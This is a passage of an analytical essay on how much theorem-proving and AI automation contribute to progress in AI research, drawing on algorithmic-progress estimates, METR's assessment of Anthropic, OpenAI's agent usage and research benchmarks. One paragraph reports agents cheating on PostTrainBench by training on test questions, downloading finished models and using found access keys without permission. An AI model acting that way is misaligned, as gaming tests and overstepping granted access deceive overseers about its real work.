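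The three papers on matrix multiplication in OpenAI's October release then lowered the limit to 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large. OpenAI's models did this with a new idea. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) explains that theorists had already shown that a broad family of extensions of the old technique could never get below 2.3078, so better optimisation within that family would not have been enough. OpenAI's models went beyond the existing framework, whereas AlphaEvolve is good at searching for the best solution within one.

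None of this reduces the computation needed for training, because methods with exponents this low have so much overhead that they would save computation only on matrices too large for any existing computer.

### Replacing the stopwatch

Simpler mathematics can sometimes replace the timing tests. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), an account of how Meta trains models on AMD's chips, describes a tool called Origami that calculates good tile sizes in microseconds. Because matrix multiplication is so regular, Origami can estimate how long the chip will spend on arithmetic and on moving data, much as the formula 2*n*³/*t* does for a simple case. The older approach was to time many options in advance and store the best ones, which is hard to do for Meta's recommendation models because they use thousands of different matrix shapes.

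*Waypoint* (2026) combines such a calculation with an evolutionary search. It models matrix multiplication on ordinary processors to find the best tile sizes for a range of matrix shapes. OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, then searches for quick rules that come close to those sizes. As with μP, a fairly simple calculation replaces many trials.

An engineer can run a training kernel on the chip and time it, but formal proof becomes more useful when the program can't be run at all. In November 2026, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) reported that teams of Gemini 4 agents had improved well-known algorithms for quantum computers, with solutions verified in Lean. For a calculation about nuclear fusion, the agents reduced a combined measure of operations and memory by a factor of 11.8. Nobody can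 time the improved version yet, because it needs 4,338 error-corrected quantum bits, far more than present machines have. Researchers can still count its operations and use a proof to establish that it computes the right thing.

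## Where the efficiency gains in language models came from

AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving is one of many changes that have made language models more efficient to train. Researchers have tried to add up more than a decade of such changes, which allows a broader test of the sceptics' reply. If machine learning advances mainly by experiment and engineering, proofs should account for little of the total gain.

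### How to measure a better method

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 100 days on a set of chips to reach a given level of error and a new one needs 25 days on the same chips, the new method has a gain of 4.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of the overall rate. They began with a formula for a language model's error:

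error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like a steady yearly increase in *N* and *D*, and fitted the formula to about 231 published models. They found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Developers also increased the amount of computation about a million-fold, which contributed more than the better methods did.

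The estimate has wide error margins. It can't separate better algorithms from better training text, and it assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the researchers who made the estimate called this assumption clearly false and noted that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### One new architecture and one correction

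In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the gains by experiment. They took a modern language model with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. AdamW, for example, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent.

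The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of four components gives 3.55, but reverting all four together reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit.

Small improvements therefore couldn't explain a gain in the thousands. The team next trained models of several sizes to compare the transformer with the LSTM. The transformer is the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM was the leading type of recurrent network before 2017. Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. As computation *C* increased, the removable part of the error fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.093) for the transformer and *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM.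 To match a tenfold increase in the transformer's computation, an LSTM therefore needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold increase.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 and added estimates for other changes.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
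| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share is measured in doublings. The total gain of 3,360-fold is about 11.7 doublings, and the first two changes account for 10.4 of them, or 88 per cent.

The total gain is much less certain than its main sources. The experiments used roughly 10,000 times less computation than the 2023 budgets. Varying the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860, though the same two changes still account for most of the gain. The estimate also leaves out better training text and stops before the rise of reasoning models.

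If this pattern is right, much of what looked like a series of discoveries was a single discovery whose benefit grew with training compute. For small models, trained with about 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only a factor of about 20, which is less than chips improve in ten years under Moore's law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which used an earlier version of the study, calculated that progress would have been about half as fast if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations.

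Other evidence also suggests that computation played the larger role at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a factor of nearly 5,000 to growth in training computation and a factor of 7.5 to algorithmic improvements that developers shared, although some developers needed up to 61 times as much computation as others to reach the same capability.

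Dependence on scale also limits what an AI that discovers algorithms could achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that even a leap in algorithm quality would not produce arbitrarily large advances until developers had the computing power to exploit it. That would be true whether the algorithms came from proofs or experiments.

### Better training text

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with every combination of seven published training recipes and seven text collections, dating from 2019 to 2025. At the largest budget, the newest text had a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe had a gain of 3.7. The oldest collection was made up of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest draws on the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

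The comparison probably understates the value of the recipes. Patel and Han argue that the main value of many design changes was to stop large training runs from breaking down, which a test on small models can't measure. Large models may also have less need for careful filtering, but the choice of text still matters at a more realistic size. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites tests by Nvidia in which models with 8 billion parameters scored between 53.2 and 60.1 on the same set of tasks, depending on which of three text collections they were trained on. This difference was larger than the gain from the new type of layer the paper proposes.

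*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, gives a rough breakdown of the savings in training a model like GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat can now train a comparable model for $73, about 600 times less. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better training text for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and engineering optimisations for 2.5. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they leave only a modest share that could have come from theorems.

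### What led to each advance

**Transformers** were designed to train faster than recurrent networks, which are slow because each step has to wait for the previous one (*Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, 2022). Removing the recurrence lets a chip process all the words of a training text at once. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) justified the design with translation experiments, in which it beat the best earlier systems by more than 2 points on a standard score and took much less time to train. They didn't prove that it would outperform recurrent networks or that its advantage would grow with scale.

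**Scaling laws** came from fitting curves to training runs. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the first version, published in 2020, implied that developers with more computing power should use most of it for larger models. In 2022, new experiments showed that they should increase model size and data equally. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same computation because it trained on four times as much text.

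The error formula shows why. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a model a quarter of the size can be trained on four times as much text with the same compute. With the constants fitted in 2022, the smaller size raises the second term from about 0.05 to 0.08, while the extra text lowers the third from about 0.24 to 0.16. The calculation is simple, but the constants come from experiments. The 2020 version of the formula was wrong partly because the models used to fit it were too small.

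Gated activations are the clearest case of trial and error. A gated layer computes two versions of its input and multiplies them, so one controls how much of the other gets through. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tried several kinds of gate in models with equal numbers of parameters and operations. The best gate reduced the error from 1.677 to 1.633. Shazeer did not explain why the gates worked.

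Six years later, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a partial explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They studied two-layer networks in a simplified setting where training is almost linear. Training time in this setting depends on the condition number, the ratio between the network's learning speeds in its fastest and slowest directions. They proved that gating lowers this ratio by a factor that grows with the number of inputs. In Gundlach and colleagues' small language model, gating saved only about 15 per cent of the computation. Developers had adopted gating long before the theorem, which would have been a poor guide to how much computation they would save.

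**Mixture of experts** is based on an analogy with a team of specialists. The model contains many sub-networks and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can store more with little extra computation per token. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) retested many published changes side by side. A mixture of experts with about five times as many parameters as the original transformer had a clearly lower error for almost the same number of operations. Gated activations also helped, but several other changes made the model worse. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a 2x efficiency gain for mixtures of experts, whereas Forethought cites later studies that found gains of 7x and 20x, increasing with scale.

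**Rotary position encoding** draws more on mathematics. It encodes a word's position by rotating the numbers that represent the word through an angle proportional to that position. Attention compares two words with a product that depends on the angle between them. The rotations for words at positions 12 and 9 differ by three steps, as do those for words at positions 112 and 109. The comparison therefore depends on the distance between the words, as the designers intended.

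FlashAttention, which speeds up attention, is based on a calculation of how much data a chip moves between its fast and slow memory. It doesn't reduce the number of operations much, so most estimates of algorithmic progress miss it.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** is the method behind reasoning models, and Forethought considers it probably the largest advance of the past few years. Its equations are much older than language models, but it took experiments to show that a model could learn to reason at length this way. Those experiments worked only once models could solve some of the problems unaided, because a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from.

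| Advance | What led to it | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Experiment, after an argument about speed | 7 (Ho and colleagues) to 352 (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| Scaling laws | Experiment, then calculation | 3.7 from the 2022 correction |
| Mixture of experts | Analogy, then experiment | 2 to 20 |
| Gated activations | Experiment | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Calculation, then experiment | 1.44 |
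| FlashAttention | Calculation | Up to 3 in training time |
| Better training text | Experiment | 12 in small models |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Experiment | About 10 for early reasoning models |

None of the eight advances began with a proof, though classifying them involves some judgement because each combined several kinds of work, and their gains aren't strictly comparable. Some began with calculation, as did maximal update parametrization and Muon, but the changes that calculation led to were among the smaller ones.

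*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this pattern to AI researchers' ability to optimise a system directly for the score they use to judge it, which lets them keep improving it without understanding why it works. Medical researchers can't do this because practical and ethical limits prevent them from trying thousands of variations on patients.

### Clark's argument

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a similar account of the field's progress in *Automating AI Research* in May 2026. He wrote that researchers mostly take a system that works, scale it up, fix what breaks and scale it up again. In his view, ideas that change the field, such as the transformer and mixture of experts, are rare, and the rest of the work is largely engineering, much of which AI systems already do well. He estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its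 own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

This view is sceptical of theory but optimistic about automation, because an AI could do most of the research without proving anything. Clark thinks even a fairly uncreative AI could keep improving AI, only more slowly. A test of fine-tuning small language models gives some idea of how far AI agents still trail human researchers. In spring 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions tuned by researchers at leading laboratories.

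Clark also doubted that success in mathematics is strong evidence of creativity elsewhere, because mathematics and computer science may be "oddly amenable" to AI. The evidence at the time was thin. In one project, people had a Gemini model attempt about 700 Erdős problems and obtained 13 solutions, only one of which they thought interesting. AI has since solved far harder problems, so mathematics suits it even better than Clark's examples suggested. This supports the idea that mathematics is unusual, but it doesn't show whether AI will be as inventive in fields where nobody can check an idea quickly.

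Gundlach and colleagues' results only partly fit Clark's account. Scaling explains why the transformer became so valuable, but the transformer was itself a rare idea, and it accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gain they measured. An AI that only scaled and repaired existing designs might have spent those years improving the LSTM instead.

Forethought argues that this matters less as budgets grow. Today a well-built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 1,000, and even a badly built one by a factor of 100, so finding the transformer would take less insight than it did in 2017. But someone would still have to think of trying it and run a large enough trial. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a design that excels at scale may, in a small test, look unremarkable or even worse than the existing one.

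### Older mathematics lies underneath

One answer to the sceptics is that counting only the proofs that led directly to a new method leaves out the mathematics that all of these experiments depend on. Programs calculate gradients with the chain rule of calculus, and networks consist largely of matrix multiplications. The usual measure of a language model's error comes from information theory. Lyu and colleagues' explanation of gating relies on a 1967 theorem about random matrices.

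The answer is true, but it doesn't show that new theorems would speed up AI research. Researchers in 2017 already had the calculus and linear algebra they needed, and any number of further proofs might have made no difference. Better evidence for the results route would be methods that were held up for lack of a theorem and improved soon after someone proved it. A count of recent advances that use mathematics less than about ten years old would also help. Polar Express, which improved Muon's matrix calculation, would qualify, but it is only one example in a large field.

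Simon and colleagues suggest that deep learning theory may come after the practice. Engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics, and early aircraft owed more to trial and error than to aerodynamics, though aerodynamic theory later led to better aircraft. If deep learning follows the same course, a record that ends in 2023 covers mostly the years before theory could be expected to help. This remains only an analogy unless the new theory also improves models. Simon and colleagues propose suitable aims, including faster training and tools for designing datasets, and ablations could measure whether a theory achieves them.

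### If proofs were rare because they were expensive

Past researchers may have chosen experiments because proofs took too much time and money. A commenter on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* wondered whether some industries could already state their problems formally but still build and test prototypes because that is cheaper than hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years. With fast, inexpensive mathematics, those industries might go through dozens of designs a day. Hilton was more cautious and wrote that formal results are not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences.

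Suppose an experiment costs $200,000, and a theorem has a 5 per cent chance of making it unnecessary. The theorem is then worth about $10,000 to the laboratory, which is less than months of a mathematician's time would cost. But it would be well worth buying at $2,000, which is roughly what OpenAI's August results cost in tokens, if that figure applied to each one. A laboratory that chose sensibly at both prices could go from using no theorems to using many, so its past behaviour would be a poor guide to what it would do at the new price.

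But the laboratory also has to find out whether the theorem applies to its networks. If that takes a $15,000 test, the theorem isn't worth the money even when the proof is free. For theorems to be worthwhile, proofs must be cheap, researchers must be able to state their questions precisely, and the assumptions must either hold for real networks or be cheap to check. Researchers may never be able to state precisely the question of which training text to choose, because nobody has a formal definition of a page worth learning from. Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested automated researchers could instead choose text by training models on different text and comparing them.

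Theory would be most valuable where experiments are most expensive, and this argument is stronger because the gains depend on scale. If small tests can miss the best designs, a laboratory has to run large tests or guess. With a theory that predicted from the designs of the LSTM and the transformer that their errors would fall with exponents of about 0.067 and 0.093, researchers would have known which one to scale up before anyone paid for a large model. A theory that gave the right balance of model size and data in 2020 could have saved developers two years of training large models on too little text.

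Proofs became much cheaper only in 2026, and developers need time to test a result and use it in a large training run. If cost was the obstacle, methods that began as AI-written theorems should start to appear in leading models over the next few years. If theorems keep accumulating but new training methods still come from comparing training runs, cost was probably not the main obstacle.

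## Measured automation of research at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI is already speeding up AI research. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before and that most of the increase is due to AI. This estimate does not show which of AI's abilities are responsible, or whether mathematics is one of them.

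### Twice the earlier pace

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and data on the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

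Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

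The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. An index of this kind gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. It chooses these numbers so that the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

comes as close as possible to the models' real scores. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more point of ability raises the score to 73 per cent. On a benchmark that is four points easier, the same improvement raises the score only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent. A few faulty questions could hide a difference that small, so the index becomes less reliable as models master its benchmarks. METR notes that this is increasingly happening to Anthropic's.

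In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more fundamentally that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. If a point near the top represents less improvement than a point lower down, models could gain points twice as fast without improving twice as fast.

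The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later increase look larger than it was. But Mowshowitz argues that while the public models alone could show a single jump, the unreleased ones continue the steeper trend.

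METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying this information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report had a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup.

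The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

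### What Anthropic's researchers credit

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI.

Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. AI helps here by writing code quickly, which changes what researchers choose to do as well as how fast they do it.

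Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's findings doesn't mention mathematics or theory. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress could include a contribution from theory, but Anthropic's own account, *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), does not suggest one. It discusses the automation of the company's research at length and mentions mathematics only in a footnote about faulty benchmark questions.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers had seen "signs of life". The speed-up so far has therefore come mostly from people working with AI.

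### What the agents work on

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met its target of building a research intern by September. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the time people worked. The ratio measures time, not useful work, so three agents that each spend a workday trying the same repair count as three workdays. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000.

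OpenAI classified the agents' output with Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. One team stopped holding sessions to help researchers fix their experiments because fewer people were coming.

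High-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens that OpenAI's agents produced. Counting tokens understates how much planning matters, since a one-line decision to test a new optimiser can lead to thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The agents often need help with smaller decisions too. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

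OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. The company warns that its computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase. Computing power was still scarce. When new security rules restricted work on the Astra models in August, researchers cut the computation they used on those models by 59 per cent in a week, but extra work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the reduction.

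Anthropic's figures also mostly concern code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The partial speed-up formula helps to show what an eightfold increase in code could mean. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considers a strict bottleneck, in which every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding used to take half of people's time, instant coding could at most double their research output, and therefore the amount of code they produce. Under this assumption, they could produce eight times as much code only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths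 of their time. If it took less, each project must now involve more code than before, perhaps because people build tools they would once have done without.

Kwa tried several standard economic models, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with these assumptions and with the conclusion.

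Staff estimates are higher still. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI let them produce about four times as much. In informal Slack polls in October, the average was about 12 times. Anthropic thought the March figure was somewhat too high, and METR treated the October figure as very loose evidence. Such estimates can also include tasks that would not have been worth doing without AI, which METR tried to avoid in its survey of technical workers.

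Faster coding has also created a new bottleneck at Anthropic, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The checking route is supposed to solve this problem, but Anthropic instead has another copy of Claude read each change. The company estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. Formal proof could catch others, though Anthropic doesn't mention using it this way.

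### Tests of research skill

Benchmarks can measure research skills separately, which helps to show what models can do without a person steering them.

| Test | Task | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training speed-up task | Make the code that trains a small model run faster | About 3 times as fast in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 |
| PostTrainBench | Improve small language models in ten hours on one chip | 25 to 28 per cent for the best agents in spring 2026, 51 per cent for the developers' own versions |
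| CORE-Bench | Reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data | About 20 per cent in 2024, nearly perfect 15 months later |
| Anthropic's next-step test | Suggest what to do next in a real investigation | Better than the human's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, 64 per cent in April 2026 |

The training speed-up task has a fixed goal, and Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how slow the original code was, so a score of 52 does not mean the company can train its real models 52 times as fast. The task tests much the same skill as AlphaEvolve's work on kernels, and it suits a system that can run many quick trials.

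PostTrainBench, the source of the fine-tuning scores that Clark discussed, gives agents more freedom. As Epoch AI describes it, an agent receives a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters and chooses its own data and training method, with no starter code or human help. The final score is an average across four models and seven benchmarks. *PostTrainBench* reports that agents can beat a model's developers on a narrow goal. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, trained a small Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools. Google's own version, which had to be good at many things at once, scored 67 per cent.

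Some agents cheated on PostTrainBench by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A laboratory that automated its research with such agents would need to check both their scores and how they got them.

The next-step test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude or the researcher had the better idea. This selection favours the AI because the researcher had gone wrong every time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If the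 two kinds of moment were equally common, the best model would have the better idea roughly 42 per cent of the time.

Anthropic has also given agents a whole research project, which was to study whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computation. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

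Most of these scores are already several months old, and some of the tests are becoming less useful. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. None of the tests isolates the contribution of mathematics. A model that makes training code run 52 times as fast may have gained that ability from mathematics, programming or general improvements in training, and its score would be the same in each case.

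### How much of the speed-up could be mathematics?

The partial speed-up formula can at least give an upper bound on how much mathematical work could have contributed directly, but it requires the share of AI research that is mathematical, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's six phases are the best available breakdown of AI research. None of them is mathematics, so most mathematical work would presumably count as designing ideas.

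A low estimate is that mathematics makes up 2 per cent of the work. If AI did that share instantly, research would go 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as fast. A high estimate is one-sixth, or about 17 per cent, which assumes that the six phases take equal time and that all of the design phase is mathematical. Research would then go 1/(5/6), or 1.2, times as fast.

Even 1.2 is well below METR's central estimate. The formula gives the gain in researchers' speed, whereas METR estimated the gain in the models' rate of improvement. Cotra explains why the gain in researchers' speed must be much larger than the gain in the models' rate of improvement.

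A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. If compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three to double the total to four, so they have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total.

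Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two are equally important:

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra concludes that AI must have sped up researchers' work by a factor of 4 to 9. The factor may now be about 10, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

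The table applies this model to the two shares for mathematics. For comparison, the last row applies it to carrying out well-defined experiments, which one of Owen's interviewees guessed takes 60 per cent of a researcher's time, on the assumption that AI makes this work eight times as fast.

| Work that AI speeds up | Share of research | Speed of that work | Speed of researchers | Rate of progress |
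|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, low share | 2% | Instant | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Mathematics, high share | 17% | Instant | 1.2 | 1.05 to 1.06 |
| Carrying out experiments | 60% | 8 times | 2.1 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

On these assumptions, doing the mathematics instantly would speed up progress by at most about 6 per cent. Speeding up experiments would add several times as much but would still not double the rate of progress. Researchers could become four times as fast only if AI helped with at least three-quarters of their work.

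The gap between the last row and METR's estimate has several possible explanations. AI may now help with nearly everything researchers do, as the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls would suggest. Faster coding may have changed the mix of work, with researchers testing many ideas they would once have skipped. Hiring may have contributed more than METR thinks, or the index may overstate the acceleration. Cotra's model may also give too much weight to computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

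None of these explanations gives theorem proving a large role. Anthropic's acceleration also began around October 2025, before OpenAI's first mathematical result of historical importance in May 2026, which is evidence against new theorems as the cause. But the calculation doesn't test the skill route. If models became good at programming and experiments partly because they had trained on mathematics, that training could be responsible for much of the speed-up even though researchers do very little mathematics.

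### Why the scores rise together

Models have become better at mathematics, coding and research over the same period, and often the same model is good at all three. Learning mathematics may have made the models better at coding and research, or all three abilities may have a common cause, such as larger models, better training text or better training methods.

The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on benchmark scores moving together. It gives each model a single ability number, which could not fit many benchmarks well if the models' ranking changed completely from one benchmark to the next. But the index's formula does not include effects of one skill on another, so it would fit equally well if mathematical ability had produced the other abilities, if coding ability had, or if neither had.

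For example, suppose three successive models have general abilities of 1, 2 and 3. Their mathematics scores are 20 times their general ability (20, 40 and 60) and their research scores are 15 times their general ability (15, 30 and 45), so the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. A laboratory then gives a copy of the third model extra mathematical training, which raises its mathematics score to 80. If mathematical skill is the source of research skill, the copy's research score should rise to 60. If both scores depended on general ability and the extra training improved only mathematics, its research score will stay at 45. The six original scores are the same in either case, so they can't show which explanation is right.

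Nearly all real scores also rise with time, so any two abilities that developers are working on will be correlated across several years of models, even if progress on one has no effect on the other.

Epoch AI has found evidence for a more specific common cause. In its study of whether AI progress had sped up, the three measures that showed acceleration were mostly about programming and mathematics. Laboratories have tried to improve both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

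Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools. Laboratories had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of test, which might explain the difference. The result is a reason not to assume that progress in mathematics automatically improves machine-learning research, although Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

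If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the common cause, it also explains why METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers. Skills that can't be checked automatically, such as choosing a research direction, might lag, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their agents suggest. But Claude has also improved on the next-step test, which has no simple right answer, so a broader ability may be improving too.

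The order of events can't show whether mathematical ability contributes to research ability, because a model with a single general ability will pass an easy test before a hard one. If the mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 2 on the index's scale and the research benchmark has a difficulty of 4, models will reach 50 per cent in mathematics first, even if mathematics contributes nothing to research. The actual order is also mixed. Models won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad before Anthropic's acceleration began, but laboratories were relying on coding agents before those models could solve important open problems.

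A laboratory could separate these explanations by including copies trained on other subjects, which the Qwen3-14B experiment lacked. It would give three copies of one strong model the same amount of extra reinforcement learning, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on a mixture of other tasks, and then test them all on unfamiliar research tasks. If the mathematics copy did best, the companies that start from mathematics would have good evidence for the skill route. If the programming copy did best, mathematics would look like a less direct route than programming. If all the copies improved equally, the choice of subject would matter much less than the training method. OpenAI and Anthropic have the models and computing power to run this test, but neither company's account of its automated research includes such a comparison.
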